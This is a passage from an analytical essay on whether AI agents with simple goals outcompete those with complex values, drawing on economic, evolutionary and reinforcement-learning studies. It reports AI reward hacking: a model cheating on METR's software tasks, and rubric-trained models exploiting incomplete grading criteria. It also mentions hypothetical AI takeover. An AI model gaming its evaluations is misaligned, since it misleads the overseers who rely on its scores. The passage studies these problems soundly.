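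The linear agent has made no mistake by its own standards. It considers a 0.6% chance of 1,024 paperclips as good as 6.2 paperclips for certain, while betting the Kelly stake would give it an expected 1.5. It therefore prefers the small chance of a huge number of paperclips to being almost certainly comfortable, even though it goes bankrupt and loses the competition for resources in nearly every possible future.

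But a linear goal can be less of a handicap in practice. If 1,000 copies of the agent bet on 1,000 separate coins and share the winnings, their joint wealth grows by almost 20% a round with little risk. A cautious group with the same opportunity would also stake nearly everything, so it would grow about as fast. The linear agent risks ruin when one event, such as a lost war, can hit all its copies together.

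A limit on total resources also makes the agent more cautious, provided it has plenty of time. Suppose it can never have more than 1,024 times its original wealth. It can stake everything each round and reach that limit in ten rounds, with a 0.6% chance of success. Or it can stake 20% a round and almost certainly reach the limit in roughly 350 rounds, if it can divide its money finely enough never to run out. If it doesn't mind waiting, the second strategy produces far more paperclips in expectation. So a patient paperclip agent in a finite universe may behave a lot like a careful investor. It risks ruining itself with reckless bets mostly when it is in a hurry or sees no upper limit.

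People with complex values can be just as reckless. In *Why might the future be good?* (2013), Christiano describes his own values as roughly aggregative, meaning he thinks a world with twice as many happy people is twice as good. Someone who applied that literally to every gamble would be just as tempted to stake everything. Having values with many separate parts may give some protection, because the first hospital usually matters more than the thousandth. But that protection comes from diminishing returns, which a simple goal can have too.

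### Firms that maximise profits and fail

Friedman's argument was about firms, and Dutta and Radner examine it in a model where firms can go bankrupt. A firm has a stock of capital that rises and falls with its uncertain earnings. The owner decides how much money to take out, and the firm fails if its capital runs out. Profit here means the expected value of the money taken out, with later payments discounted.

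The model also assumes diminishing returns, so once the firm's capital passes a certain level, an extra dollar is worth less to the owner inside the firm than withdrawn. An owner who maximises profit therefore withdraws only the capital above that level. These withdrawals keep the firm's capital from growing any further, so a long enough run of losses will exhaust it. Such a run is certain to come eventually, so the firm fails with probability 1.

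An owner can improve the firm's chance of survival by giving up some profit, taking out less than the firm earns on average. The capital then tends to grow, and a bigger reserve makes failure less and less likely, so the firm has some chance of lasting for ever.

Dutta and Radner's formulas for the simplest version of the model show how long failure might take. Suppose a firm earns \$1 million a year on average, with a standard deviation of about \$3.2 million. At a discount rate of 5% a year, the most profitable ceiling is about \$12.5 million, and a firm that has reached it lasts another 43 years on average. At a discount rate of 2%, the ceiling rises to about \$21 million and the average life to about 300 years. If the owner of a firm with \$12.5 million instead withdraws a steady \$500,000 a year, half the firm's average earnings, the firm has a 71% chance of never failing. A profit-maximising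 firm lasts much longer if it is more patient, but it has a ceiling at any discount rate above zero.

Dutta and Radner argue that investors will fund an owner who cares about things besides profit, because they demand only the going rate of return. A firm with better opportunities than the marginal firm can pay that rate and still have money left over, which its owner can keep in reserve. If new firms keep entering and some of them behave this way, these longer-lived firms accumulate while profit maximisers keep failing and being replaced. In the long run, almost none of the surviving firms are profit maximisers. This conclusion fails if everyone can instantly copy the most productive firm without limit, because investors would then accept nothing less than the maximum return.

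The result counts firms rather than resources, and many small surviving firms may together own less than one large firm that soon fails. Dutta and Radner mention a related model, by Dutta and Rangarajan Sundaram, in which firms that aim to survive dominate the population while the few remaining profit maximisers hold most of the wealth. They also acknowledge that the threat of a takeover might limit how much money an owner can keep in the firm. The result also depends on how profit is defined. If profit meant earnings instead of payments to the owner, as in the models of the economists Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter, fully rational profit maximisers would prevail.

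The goal "take out as much money as possible, and preferably soon" is short and easy to check, but it fails in this model because it takes resources out of the competition. A paperclip agent would run the same risk if it made paperclips as it went along, but not if it waited until its position was secure. A civilisation that built hospitals as it went along would also run this risk, however complicated its reasons for building them.

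### Patient altruists and patient fanatics

If selection favours patience, concern for the distant future may spread. Christiano argued this in 2013, against the common fear that evolution and competition will eliminate altruism and leave only ruthless self-interest. He pointed out that patient investors accumulate more wealth. People who care about the future may also have more children to influence it, and people who care about the government in 100 years will use their political influence to shape it instead of seeking quick victories. He concluded that the most influential people in a thousand years will be those who care about that time today, and called this one of the most solid features of an uncertain future.

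Selfishness has no inherent advantage in this argument, since altruists have just as much reason to gather resources before pursuing their goals. But preferences about one's own life in the next few decades will lose influence, because people use up resources satisfying them. Christiano expected most of the remaining preferences to be fairly altruistic, since people tend to be more public-spirited about the far future than about next week.

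Christiano offered two explanations for why history doesn't look much like this. The first is that animals and organisations rarely plan backwards from distant goals, so evolution has had to work through short-sighted drives. The second is that people can't copy their values into their successors. A charitable foundation can only grow by hiring staff, so its values gradually drift back towards those of the general population. He thought advanced AI might remove both obstacles by making it possible to build agents that plan for the long run and pass on their values unchanged.

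A commenter on *Why might the future be good?* doubted that such agents would be efficient enough to survive competition from other designs. Christiano answered that a competitor that couldn't reason about the future seemed weak in the long run, unless it won by doing something irreversible, such as killing everyone else. The market models leave out this rather large exception, because their traders can't gain anything by killing each other.

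Christiano's later essay on strategy-stealing treated people's spending on the present as a one-time loss of share to an AI that spends nothing on it. In the coin market, this holds only if people manage some of their wealth as patiently as the AI does. Suppose an AI and a group of people start with equal wealth, and the people put 10% of theirs into a fund for the distant future, which they manage with the same discount factor as the AI, 0.99. They manage the other 90% with a discount factor of 0.98. After 500 periods the AI has between nine and ten times as much as the people, and the ratio never exceeds ten. If the people manage everything with a discount factor of 0.98, the ratio is 160:1 after 500 periods and keeps rising. People with complex values can therefore keep a stable share, but only if they resist the temptation to spend the fund's returns.

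Patience also favours anyone who happens to be patient, including people with terrible aims. Crawford (2024), in *Should we expect the future to be good?*, objects that religious and political fanatics often care intensely about the long-run future. He models the spread of values with the replicator equation, in which $x_i$ is the share of the population that belongs to group $i$, $f_i$ is the rate at which the group spreads, and $\bar{f}$ is the average rate for the whole population:

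$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = x_i\,(f_i - \bar{f})$$

A group gains share whenever it spreads faster than average, and the ratio between two groups changes in the same way as the ratio between two growing fortunes.

In a population of just two groups, altruists who care about the long run and people who care only about the near future, the altruists eventually take over if they spread faster. Crawford starts them at 1% of the population and gives them a rate 10% higher than everyone else's. He writes that they reach 5% within seven steps, but his equation gives only about 2% after seven steps and takes about 17 to reach 5%. His figures for a 50% advantage are correct, and the altruists reach 10% within five steps and 60% within ten. The error doesn't affect his argument, but it understates how long a small advantage takes to have an effect. If a step is a decade, the altruists need about 170 years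 to reach 5%, instead of 70.

Crawford then adds fanatics, who start at 0.2% and spread at a rate of 1.8, compared with 1.5 for the altruists and 1 for everyone else. Crawford reports that the altruists' share peaks at just over 20% after about eight steps. By then the fanatics already make up about half of the population, and by about step 21 the altruists are back at 1%. The altruists grow faster than the short-sighted majority throughout, as Christiano predicted, but the fanatics gain most of the share that the majority loses.

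The numbers are invented, and Crawford admits that no fanatical group is likely to spread faster than the altruists forever. He finds it equally implausible that the altruists would always spread faster than every fanatical group. He takes the fanatics seriously partly because their movements create strong loyalty and often offer a simple, clear and emotionally compelling ideology, which people can easily understand and pass on, especially in a crisis. In peaceful and prosperous times, the altruists' impartial concern for everyone may be more attractive. Altruists may also have better judgement and cooperate more easily with others, which would give each altruist more influence than a fanatic.

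An easily explained ideology is simple in a different sense from the paperclip goal. Its simplicity helps it recruit people, who already have other values and might give some of them up, whereas an AI system that can copy itself doesn't need to convert anyone. A movement that grows quickly during a crisis may also shrink afterwards. Crawford gives an example in which altruists start at 5% and spread at a steady rate of 1.5, while fanatical groups that start at 9.5% each take turns spreading at a rate of 2 and otherwise spread at 0.8. Some fanatical group is always spreading faster than the altruists, but the altruists eventually outnumber the fanatics. If there are ten fanatical groups and each has its turn a tenth of the time, each group's average rate is 0.92.

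## Goals that can be checked are easier to train for

Crawford's altruists and the investors in the coin market have their goals from the start, but developers have to train an AI system to pursue one. How much training improves a system depends partly on how cheaply and reliably someone can score what it does. If a developer has \$1 million to spend on grading, that buys a billion grades from a program at a tenth of a cent each, or 20,000 from experts at \$50 each.

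The paperclip agent seems to have an advantage because a machine can count paperclips, whereas the civilisation needs people to judge things like whether a concert was good. The size of this advantage depends on how much worse AI systems perform when people have to judge the work, and on whether the civilisation needs that kind of work to keep up.

### The cost of pointing and the cost of the values

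The alignment tax is the extra burden of making an AI system pursue the intended values. In *Can goodness compete?*, Carlsmith divides it into the effort of pointing an AI at good values and the disadvantage that comes from the content of those values. For example, the civilisation may spend years and a lot of money teaching its AI what fairness is. Once the AI understands fairness and cares about it, it will still turn down the bank robbery that the paperclip agent would consider. Better training methods can reduce the effort of teaching but not the disadvantage of refusing, because the civilisation wanted an AI that refuses.

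The difficulty of checking a goal is part of the cost of pointing, and whether it compounds depends on the form it takes. Suppose the civilisation's AI reaches every level of ability one year after the paperclip agent does, and the civilisation's resources follow the same path a year late. If both sides' resources grow by 5% a year, the civilisation always has about 95% as much as its rival. If they double every year, it always has half as much. In both cases the delay is a one-off setback, though a large one when growth is fast. But if the civilisation's AI falls further behind each year, or stays less efficient for ever, there is a growth gap, and the disadvantage compounds.

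### Training on answers that a program can check

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and reward. When a program can check the answers, developers call the method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open-source language models, describes the usual reward as a binary signal of whether the answer is right or the task is done. The model makes several attempts at a problem, the program marks each one 1 or 0, and gradient descent makes the better attempts more likely.

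Suppose the model makes eight attempts at a maths problem, scoring 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and gets two right, for an average of 0.25. A common version of the method weights each attempt by its score minus the average, so each correct attempt gets 0.75 and each wrong one gets −0.25. Training then makes the model more likely to reason as it did in the two correct attempts and less likely to reason as it did in the other six. Nobody has to show it how to solve the problem. But if all eight attempts fail, none is better than the average, and the model learns nothing from them.

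The AI researcher Jason Wei proposes in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that the ease of training an AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. He considers a task verifiable if everyone agrees on what a good solution is and if a checker can assess a solution in seconds, assess many at once, give verdicts that closely follow real quality, and rank solutions instead of only passing or failing them. He expects AI to solve every solvable problem with these properties within a few years. In a passage that Willison (2025) quotes, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy likewise says that verifiability best predicts what neural networks can learn to do well.

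Wei's main evidence is that AI systems have solved most of the benchmarks that researchers use to compare them, and that most benchmarks are easy to verify. This evidence is weaker than it looks because, as he notes, a benchmark that is hard to verify is unlikely to become popular. Researchers would then have few well-known failures to count against the law. The reasoning behind the law is more convincing. A network can learn more when it gets many clear signals in quick succession, and *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) points out that a reward from a program also has no noise from people disagreeing. *Navigating the Conceptual Multiverse* (2026) gives poetry and philosophy as examples of fields whose standards are hard for developers to turn into a reward.

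A goal can be simple to state but hard to check, so none of this favours simple goals as such. Wei mentions a diet of only bison and broccoli, which would take years to test. The paperclip goal is also hard to check over a long time horizon. A developer can count the paperclips a system makes by Friday, but not the paperclips that would exist in a million years if the system took over a galaxy. A system that competes for the distant future must have skills such as strategy, diplomacy and judging which technologies will matter, and nobody can score those quickly, whether the system has simple goals or complex values.

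The civilisation can also use checkable goals as a step towards its own goals. If it gathers flexible influence first, it can train an AI to earn money, which is easy to measure. But nobody can measure some other parts of flexible influence, such as whether people still really control the money. A civilisation that trained only on income could end up with an AI like Sundar Pichai's in Hubinger's example.

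Even in fields with right answers, checking them can be difficult. *CAPE* (2025) cites an analysis by Su and colleagues in which only 60.3% of maths problems and only 45.4% of more complex questions from several fields had a single numerical answer that simple rules could verify. According to *VerifyBench* (2025), rule-based checkers often reject correct answers because their form is unusual, while large general-purpose language models accept more forms but are also more likely to pass wrong answers.

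*K2-Horizon* describes a worse failure, in which the people who wrote a problem make the same mistake in the reference solution and in the checker. The checker then accepts the reference solution and rejects every correct answer. Such a problem looks very hard because no system solves it. Sometimes the systems are at fault, as when all four attempts at a materials-science problem divided by 1,000 where they should have multiplied. To tell these cases apart, the developers substitute the expected answer back into the original problem. Checkers therefore need checking too, but once per problem rather than once per attempt.

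### Code that passes its tests

Automated tests check whether code runs correctly, while a project's maintainers decide whether it is good enough to include. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, compared these standards on the same code in its *Research Update* (2025). It gave 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects to an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. The agent's code passed all the human-written tests 38% of the time. METR's staff reviewed 15 of the submissions and found none that a maintainer could have accepted unchanged.

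Only four of those 15 had passed the tests. One of the four still had a fault in its main function, all four lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had poor or missing documentation. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix a submission that had passed, compared with the 1.3 hours the tasks had originally taken. The projects had unusually high standards, and METR's staff were not their maintainers.

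A larger comparison by METR (2026) addressed some of these problems. Four maintainers reviewed 296 pieces of code written by five AI models, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written each one. They also reviewed human code that the projects had accepted years before, and approved 68% of it. METR used that figure as the baseline, since reviewers don't always approve even good human work. After this adjustment, the maintainers would still have rejected about half of the AI code that passed its tests. The models scored about 24 percentage points lower with maintainers than on the automated tests.

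This gap may be growing, but METR's figures fit a constant delay about as well. Scores from maintainers rose by 9.6 percentage points a year less than automated scores, with a standard error of 5.5 points. When METR kept only the models that had been the best available at their release, the difference was 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. The newest model in the comparison dates from September 2025, and no model could revise its work after criticism, as a human programmer normally would.

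Training on automated tests also may not have caused the gap. Maintainers want more than code that passes the tests, so some passing code would be unacceptable however the model was trained. To isolate the effect of training, researchers would have to train similar models, some on tests and others on maintainers' verdicts, and compare them.

Finished products show a similar pattern. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. With the full range of AI tools, commits (recorded sets of code changes) rose by 180%, projects by 50%, and releases by only 30%. Most of the app marketplaces the paper examined had more new apps, but total use of new apps did not increase.

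Demirer and colleagues attribute this to human bottlenecks. People still have to review code and decide what to release, so producing more code helps little if they can't keep up. The researchers estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort, meaning one is a poor replacement for the other. In a standard production formula with this elasticity and equal weight on both, doubling AI output raises the total by 21%, and increasing AI output without limit raises it by only 26%.

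The tasks that remain with people mostly need judgement, so the result fits the idea that AI advances faster where answers can be checked. But releases could also lag for other reasons, such as the time it takes to plan them or find customers. And the need for human judgement slows everyone who wants working products. A firm that made only paperclips would also need someone to decide whether its new factory software was safe to switch on.

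### Paying for the work that can be counted

Employers faced this problem long before AI developers did. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed it in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991), which asks how to pay a worker who has several duties when only some of them are easy to measure. Imagine a surgeon in one of the civilisation's hospitals who divides the week between operations and follow-up care. The hospital can count operations, but it can't tell how good the follow-up care is. If the surgeon spends $x$ hours on operations and $y$ hours on follow-up, earns a salary $w$ and gets a bonus $b$ for each hour's worth of operations, the surgeon's payoff is

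$$w + bx - C(x+y)$$

Here $C$ is the personal burden of working, which depends only on the total hours. We assume it is lowest at 40 hours, because the surgeon likes having some work to do. Without a bonus, the surgeon works 40 hours and doesn't mind how they are divided, so the hospital can ask for 20 hours of each. With any bonus at all, every hour moved from follow-up to operations earns the surgeon $b$ without adding to $C$, so the surgeon stops doing follow-up altogether.

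Suppose the value to patients is $\sqrt{xy}$, where $x$ is hours spent operating and $y$ is hours spent on follow-up, so neither is worth anything without the other. Splitting 40 hours equally gives a value of 20, and a surgeon who only operates gives 0. A more conscientious surgeon might respond to the bonus by operating for 36 hours and keeping four for follow-up. The hospital would then record 80% more operations than under the equal split, while the value to patients would fall from 20 to 12. In this example the best bonus is zero, even though the hospital can count operations perfectly.

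Training an AI only on automated tests is like paying the surgeon only for operations, and the missing documentation noted in METR's reviews resembles the neglected follow-up care. An employer with complex values has to find ways to measure the other duties or use weaker incentives. If weaker incentives lead people to do less work year after year, the civilisation will grow more slowly than a rival that can pay by the piece.

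But the rival may not be able to pay by the piece either. If a paperclip factory pays its workers for each paperclip, they will run the machines too hard and skip the maintenance. The owner has a single goal, but the workers still have to both make paperclips and maintain the machines, and maintenance is hard to measure. One solution in Holmström and Milgrom's analysis is to let the worker own the machine, so that the worker pays for the damage. The simple goal makes it easier to tell whether the factory as a whole is succeeding, but it doesn't make it easy to reward everyone who contributes.

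### When a score stops measuring the goal

Writing about monetary policy in 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart said that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. The popular version of Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

In its mild form, the law follows from ordinary measurement error. Suppose a company considers 1,000 plans, and each plan's score is its true worth plus a random error. If worth and error each follow a bell curve centered on 0 with a standard deviation of 1, the plan with the highest score will score about 4.6 on average but be worth only about 2.3. The best of the 1,000 plans is worth about 3.2. Considering more plans still helps, because the top scorer among a million is usually worth more than the top scorer among 1,000. The law takes its severe form when some plans raise the score without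 doing the job. A more thorough search then finds more of those plans, and the winner's true worth can fall as its score rises.

In June 2026, METR (2026) ran into this problem when it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. METR measures a model's ability by the length of the software tasks it completes half the time, where length is the time a skilled person needs. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated, gaining points in ways the task doesn't allow, more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic setup. METR normally counts such attempts as failures, which gave an estimate of 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours.

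METR considered none of these numbers a robust measurement. The largest is more than 20 times the smallest, and they differ only in how METR treated attempts that had earned points improperly. These software tasks were scored automatically, which is close to the ideal case for Wei's law, but people still had to decide which successes were genuine before the scores could be interpreted. As models get better at finding ways to score, a checkable objective may need more human judgement, which reduces its advantage in training.

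Goodhart's law is a problem for people who choose a simple score as a substitute for something they can't measure. It doesn't apply to the final goal of an agent that wants paperclips for their own sake, because that agent isn't using paperclips as a measure of anything else. But a developer who wanted to build such an agent would have to train it on some count of paperclips, and the result might care about something other than paperclips. An agent that controls thousands of factories also has to judge their managers, human or artificial, by scores that the managers can learn to inflate.

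### A maze where heading for the exit fails

A simple score can also mislead a search even when it measures exactly the right thing. In *Abandoning Objectives* (2011), Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley evolved small neural networks to steer a simulated robot through a maze. In one set of runs, they bred each generation from the networks whose robots had finished closest to the exit. Their harder maze had dead ends near the exit, and a robot had to move away from the exit before it could reach it. Networks that started down the right path scored worse than those stuck in a dead end, so they died out. Only 3 of 40 runs found the exit.

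In another set of runs, Lehman and Stanley ignored the distance to the exit and bred from networks whose robots finished far from where other robots had finished. This method, which they called novelty search, found the exit in 39 of 40 runs.

The result depends on the maze having walls all round it. Once the robots had been to all the easy places, they could only do something new by learning to get past the obstacles. When Lehman and Stanley opened the outer wall, robots could always find somewhere new by wandering into empty space, and novelty search rarely found the exit either. The result also depends on measuring novelty by where the robot finished, since rewarding new ways of spinning on the spot would probably not have helped.

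The experiment shows that rewarding every step towards a goal can be a bad way to reach it. It doesn't show that simple scores fail, because novelty search is itself a short rule that a program can score. People with many interests have some protection against pursuing a goal too directly, because they explore things for their own sake, and occasionally a hobby turns out to be useful. A paperclip agent that understood this problem could explore too. It would be at a disadvantage mainly if it couldn't tell in advance that the direct route would fail, or if its training had rewarded only progress towards paperclips.

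### Rubrics and learned judges

Developers have tried to make complex goals easier to score by writing rubrics, lists of criteria that a language model uses to grade each answer. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) was an early paper on this approach. A rubric for a medical answer might give points for asking about allergies and for recommending a doctor in an emergency. The grading model doesn't need to be able to write excellent answers itself. *The Future of Facts* (2026) describes how language models tend to be better at verifying answers than at producing them, much as people find it easier to recognise a name than to recall it.

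Rubrics allow reinforcement learning on open-ended questions, and they can also improve training in fields where answers can be checked. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) reports that one project got better results by using verifiable rewards for problems with fixed answers and rubrics for open-ended ones than by using either alone. It also describes rubrics that deduct points for bad reasoning in maths, which a check of the final answer would miss.

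But models learn to satisfy the rubric. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) compared a model's scores from its training grader with its scores from a stronger judge. On difficult medical questions, the gap widened from 29% to as much as 44% during training. On research questions, the stronger judge's score fell 22 points from its peak. The stronger judge cost 20 times as much, so the researchers used it only occasionally. To keep the model from relying on a fixed list of criteria, they left out randomly chosen ones during training.

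A better grader does not make up for an incomplete rubric. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), models trained with weak graders learned, for example, to get full credit for meeting only part of a criterion. Stronger graders reduced this. But when the rubric left out important kinds of failure, judges using the rubric preferred the trained model, while judges working without a rubric preferred the model from before the training. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) tries to reduce such exploitation by having a program check as many of the criteria as possible. This makes the reward more reliable by shifting it back towards what can be checked.

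Developers can also train a model directly on people's choices, without a list of criteria. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, measured how much this adds. They collected 317 million judgements of 2.8 million texts in seven fields, including software, mathematics, journalism and fiction. The judgements included upvotes, prizes and editors' decisions. They then compared how well three methods predicted these judgements: programs, programs combined with written rubrics, and a model that had also learned from the texts and choices.

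Programs captured between 13% and 80% of what the full model could predict, depending on the field. Adding rubrics helped, but they still missed 34–39% in creative writing and academic peer review, the fields with the largest gaps. Even in mathematics and coding, they missed up to 26% and 28% respectively. When the full model and the rubrics disagreed about which paper would be cited most, the full model was right 4.4 times as often. A civilisation may therefore be able to train an AI on preferences it can't put into words, if it has enough examples of people acting on them.

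Those examples aren't the same as the civilisation's values. People upvote stories for all sorts of reasons, and Spangher and colleagues had to remove many misleading clues from the data. They also found that the more they emphasised written criteria in a model, the more of the unwritten preferences it lost. Across 28 tasks, unwritten preferences tended to make up a larger share when more people took part in the judgement, though the correlation was only moderate. If the same is true of moral and political values, which they did not study, a whole civilisation will find it harder than a single editor to write down what it wants.

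## Whether selection produces one goal or many drives

Developers choose which behaviour to reward, but an AI system may come to want something other than what they intended. Evolution produced a similar mismatch. Natural selection favours whatever leaves the most surviving descendants, but animals don't pursue that directly. They want food, water, warmth, sex, safety and company, and people want much more. This suggests that selection for a single quantity doesn't reliably produce agents with a single goal.

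### Why animals have appetites

In *Information, evolution and utility*, the economists Samuelson and Swinkels (2006) ask why people want anything besides successful descendants. They show that an agent that fully understood how the world works would do best if it wanted only successful descendants, because any extra fondness for food or sex would sometimes lead it to choose badly. But an agent that misjudges some situations can do better if it also likes certain actions for their own sake.

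In their model, an agent has a chance to eat some food, and getting at the food may be dangerous. If it eats, it survives long enough to reproduce with probability $p$. If it doesn't, the probability is $q$. The agent has only imperfect signs of both, from which it forms an estimate $\delta$ of the difference $p - q$. Survival is worth 1 to the agent, and the act of eating is worth an extra $y$, so it eats whenever

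$$y + \delta > 0$$

Samuelson and Swinkels treat natural selection as a designer who sets $y$ to make survival as likely as possible. If $\Delta$ is the true difference between $p$ and $q$, the best $y$ satisfies

$$E[\Delta \mid \delta = -y] = 0$$

The agent is undecided when $\delta = -y$, so this condition means that whenever it is undecided, eating and not eating are equally good on average. An agent with no appetite ($y = 0$) is undecided when it thinks its chance of survival is the same whether or not it eats. If it is right on average, it needs no appetite, but if eating is usually the better choice in those cases, a liking for food improves its decisions.

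In one example, the agent can see its exact chance $p$ of surviving if it eats the food, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The chance of surviving without the food is always 1/3, but the agent doesn't know this, and its guess is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. An agent with no appetite survives 50% of the time. The best appetite, $y = 1/3$, raises this to about 52.5%. An agent with no appetite that knew the 1/3 figure would survive about 55.6% of the time.

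An advantage of 2.5 percentage points is enough to decide a long competition. If the two kinds of agent start in equal numbers and all survivors have the same number of young, agents with the appetite outnumber those without it by about 124 to 1 after 100 generations. But the same appetite harms an agent that knows the true value, because it would make the agent eat the food however dangerous it was. The agent's chance of survival would fall from 55.6% to 50%.

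Samuelson and Swinkels argue that natural selection produces tastes rather than better judgement because a taste is much easier to adjust than a belief. Some people like carrots slightly more than others do, and selection can act on that difference without anyone knowing about vitamin A. Evolving a brain with built-in knowledge of vitamin A and its effects would take far more trial and error. Individuals can't learn this for themselves either, since nobody has enough children to work out which nutrients lead to healthy births. They cite Robson, another economist, for the related point that an agent learns faster from intermediate rewards. An animal, for example, may have thousands of meals to learn from but only a few litters.

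The theory also predicts which appetites an agent will have. An agent doesn't need to like an action for its own sake if it already understands what the action leads to. An agent that likes sex and knows how to get it, for instance, doesn't also need to like courtship. Urges should be strongest where the agent's own judgement is least informative. People can choose not to blink for only a few seconds, for example, and they rarely have good evidence that they should stop for longer.

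A want can even depend on what is within reach. In another of Samuelson and Swinkels's examples, hunters can judge the dangers of a hunt fairly well, but not the danger of skipping a meal, because a famine may follow many years of plenty. If they loved steak enough never to skip a meal, they would also go on hunts that they rightly thought too dangerous. They do better if they like steak moderately but are also unhappy to leave one uneaten when it is in front of them, since that unhappiness doesn't affect the decision to go hunting. Samuelson and Swinkels think it explains why people can leave cashews in the pantry but not in a bowl on the table.

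The paperclip agent might also benefit from an appetite. If it often underestimates how useful electricity will be, it could make more paperclips by liking electricity for its own sake. But it would then want two things, and it would sometimes choose electricity when paperclips would have been better by its original standard. So when agents have limited judgement, selection can turn a simple goal into a more complex one. Selection won't necessarily produce human values, though, since an agent could have many appetites and still not care about fairness.

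Christiano thinks evolution relied on such drives because animals plan so poorly, and he expects this pressure to disappear. He notes in *Why might the future be good?* that organisations have had a similar problem, because those that value expansion for its own sake expand more easily than those that must keep reminding themselves what the expansion is for. If people build organisations or machines that can expand simply because it is useful, he expects natural selection to stop favouring some over others because of their values.

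The eating example supports him up to a point, since better knowledge turned a helpful appetite into a harmful one. But appetites become useless only if an agent judges well in every situation that matters, and general intelligence may not be enough for that. Competition between very capable agents will probably create situations that are new to all of them, and even a brilliant agent can misjudge those. Better planning also doesn't remove existing appetites. People who understand nutrition still like sugar, and most would rather eat less of it than lose the taste for it.

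### Rewards for a machine that cannot see far ahead

Researchers have tested the same idea on artificial agents. Designers usually reward a reinforcement learning agent for exactly what they want. In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Lewis and colleagues separate the designer's goal from the agent's reward. A fitness function scores the agent's whole life, while a reward function supplies the signals it learns from. The researchers then search for the reward function that leads agents to the highest average fitness across a range of environments.

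Singh and colleagues took this idea from research on animal curiosity. Hungry rats will sometimes explore a strange place instead of eating, and they will cross an electrified grid to do it. Monkeys will press a bar for a chance to look out of a window. Children explore very soon after birth, before they have had much chance to learn that exploring leads to food. Singh and colleagues conclude that exploration is probably rewarding in itself because it contributed to reproductive success in the past.

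Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, tried this with a simulated bird looking for worms. The bird lives in a small grid with three dead-end corridors, one of which always has a worm at the end. When the bird eats it, a new worm appears at the end of one of the other two. The designer wants the bird to eat as many worms as possible. The alternative reward adds a bonus for actions the bird hasn't recently taken in the same situation. The researchers set how much each part counts by searching over possible weights.

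In the first experiment, the bird could see the worm but plan only a limited number of steps ahead, and it sometimes needed to plan eight steps ahead to foresee a meal. Birds that could plan ahead, but by fewer than eight steps, did much better with the alternative reward. In some cases they matched birds that planned two steps further ahead and wanted only worms. Birds that could plan eight steps ahead did best when they wanted only worms. The alternative reward didn't help birds with no foresight either, because they moved at random whatever they wanted.

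In the second experiment, the bird could plan as far ahead as it liked, but it couldn't see the worm until it reached it, and it didn't remember which corridors it had already checked. Sorg and colleagues report these results per step, and the last column converts them to totals for a run of 200,000 steps:

| Agent | Worms per step | Worms in 200,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Wants only worms | 0.0000086 | about 2 |
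| Moves at random | 0.0060 | 1,200 |
| Wants worms and novelty | 0.0745 | 14,900 |
| Remembers where it has looked | 0.1153 | 23,060 |

The bird that wanted only worms ate almost none, far fewer than a bird that moved at random. The best combination of drives gave novelty almost seven times as much weight as worms. A bird with this combination ate about 65% as many worms as the one with a proper memory, although it knew no more about where they were than the bird that wanted only worms.

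The extra drive here is short and easy to check, like the novelty search that solved Lehman and Stanley's maze. The experiment therefore shows that adding one drive can help, but not that adding many would. It also doesn't show that the paperclip agent would be at a permanent disadvantage. Unlike the worm-only bird, which had no way of noticing its problem, an agent that knew its memory was poor could keep notes or follow a rule to try a different corridor each time.

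### One learner or four

*Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives* (Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues, 2022) compared two ways for an agent to combine the several drives it has to satisfy. A homeostatic drive switches off once its need is met, as thirst does after a drink. The simulated animal had four such needs, and the resource for each was most plentiful in a different corner of a grid. Its internal level of each resource kept falling slowly, so it couldn't stay in one corner for long.

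One design was a single neural network that learned from a combined reward. With $h_i$ as the current level for need $i$ and 5 as the target, the total drive was

$$D = \sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{4} |5 - h_i|^4}$$

and the reward at each step was the amount by which $D$ fell. The other design had four smaller networks, each with a reward based on one need alone. Each network gave every possible move a score, and the animal made the move with the highest total. Both designs had about 1.09 million adjustable parameters in all.

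The single learner performed best when it began with a long period of random moves. The four learners did as well or better with almost no random moves, perhaps because each learned about new places while the others were in control. They also brought the four levels to their targets sooner. Halfway through the run, Dulberg and colleagues fixed one of the levels at 20. The single learner lost control of the other levels and didn't clearly recover, while the four learners performed much as before.

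The formula may explain part of this last result. If three needs are at their targets and the fourth is 2 units short, reducing the shortfall to 1 earns the single learner a reward of 3. Once another level is stuck 15 units above its target, the same improvement earns only about 0.03. The single learner therefore got almost no reward for looking after its remaining needs, while the separate rewards for those needs hadn't changed. Basing the single learner's reward on the sum of the four squared shortfalls would have avoided this problem, though it might still have responded poorly to a level it had never seen before.

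*Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt in complex changing worlds* (2023), a later paper on the same comparison, reports similar advantages in various environments. It also finds that the divided agents coped well as the number of conflicting needs increased. Its analysis suggests that this was because they explored without being told to and stored what they learned more efficiently.

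Both designs had the same four needs, so these experiments don't compare a simple goal with complex values. They suggest that an agent with many needs can pursue them fairly efficiently if it divides the work. This would help the civilisation, which already divides its work between hospitals, farms and concert halls, but a paperclip agent could also divide its work, with one part for mining and another for machine repair. The simulated animals also gave very little weight to later rewards. In the 2022 experiments, a reward ten steps away counted for about a thousandth as much as an immediate one. Dulberg and colleagues chose this setting because it suited the single learner best.

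### Why training might favour short goals

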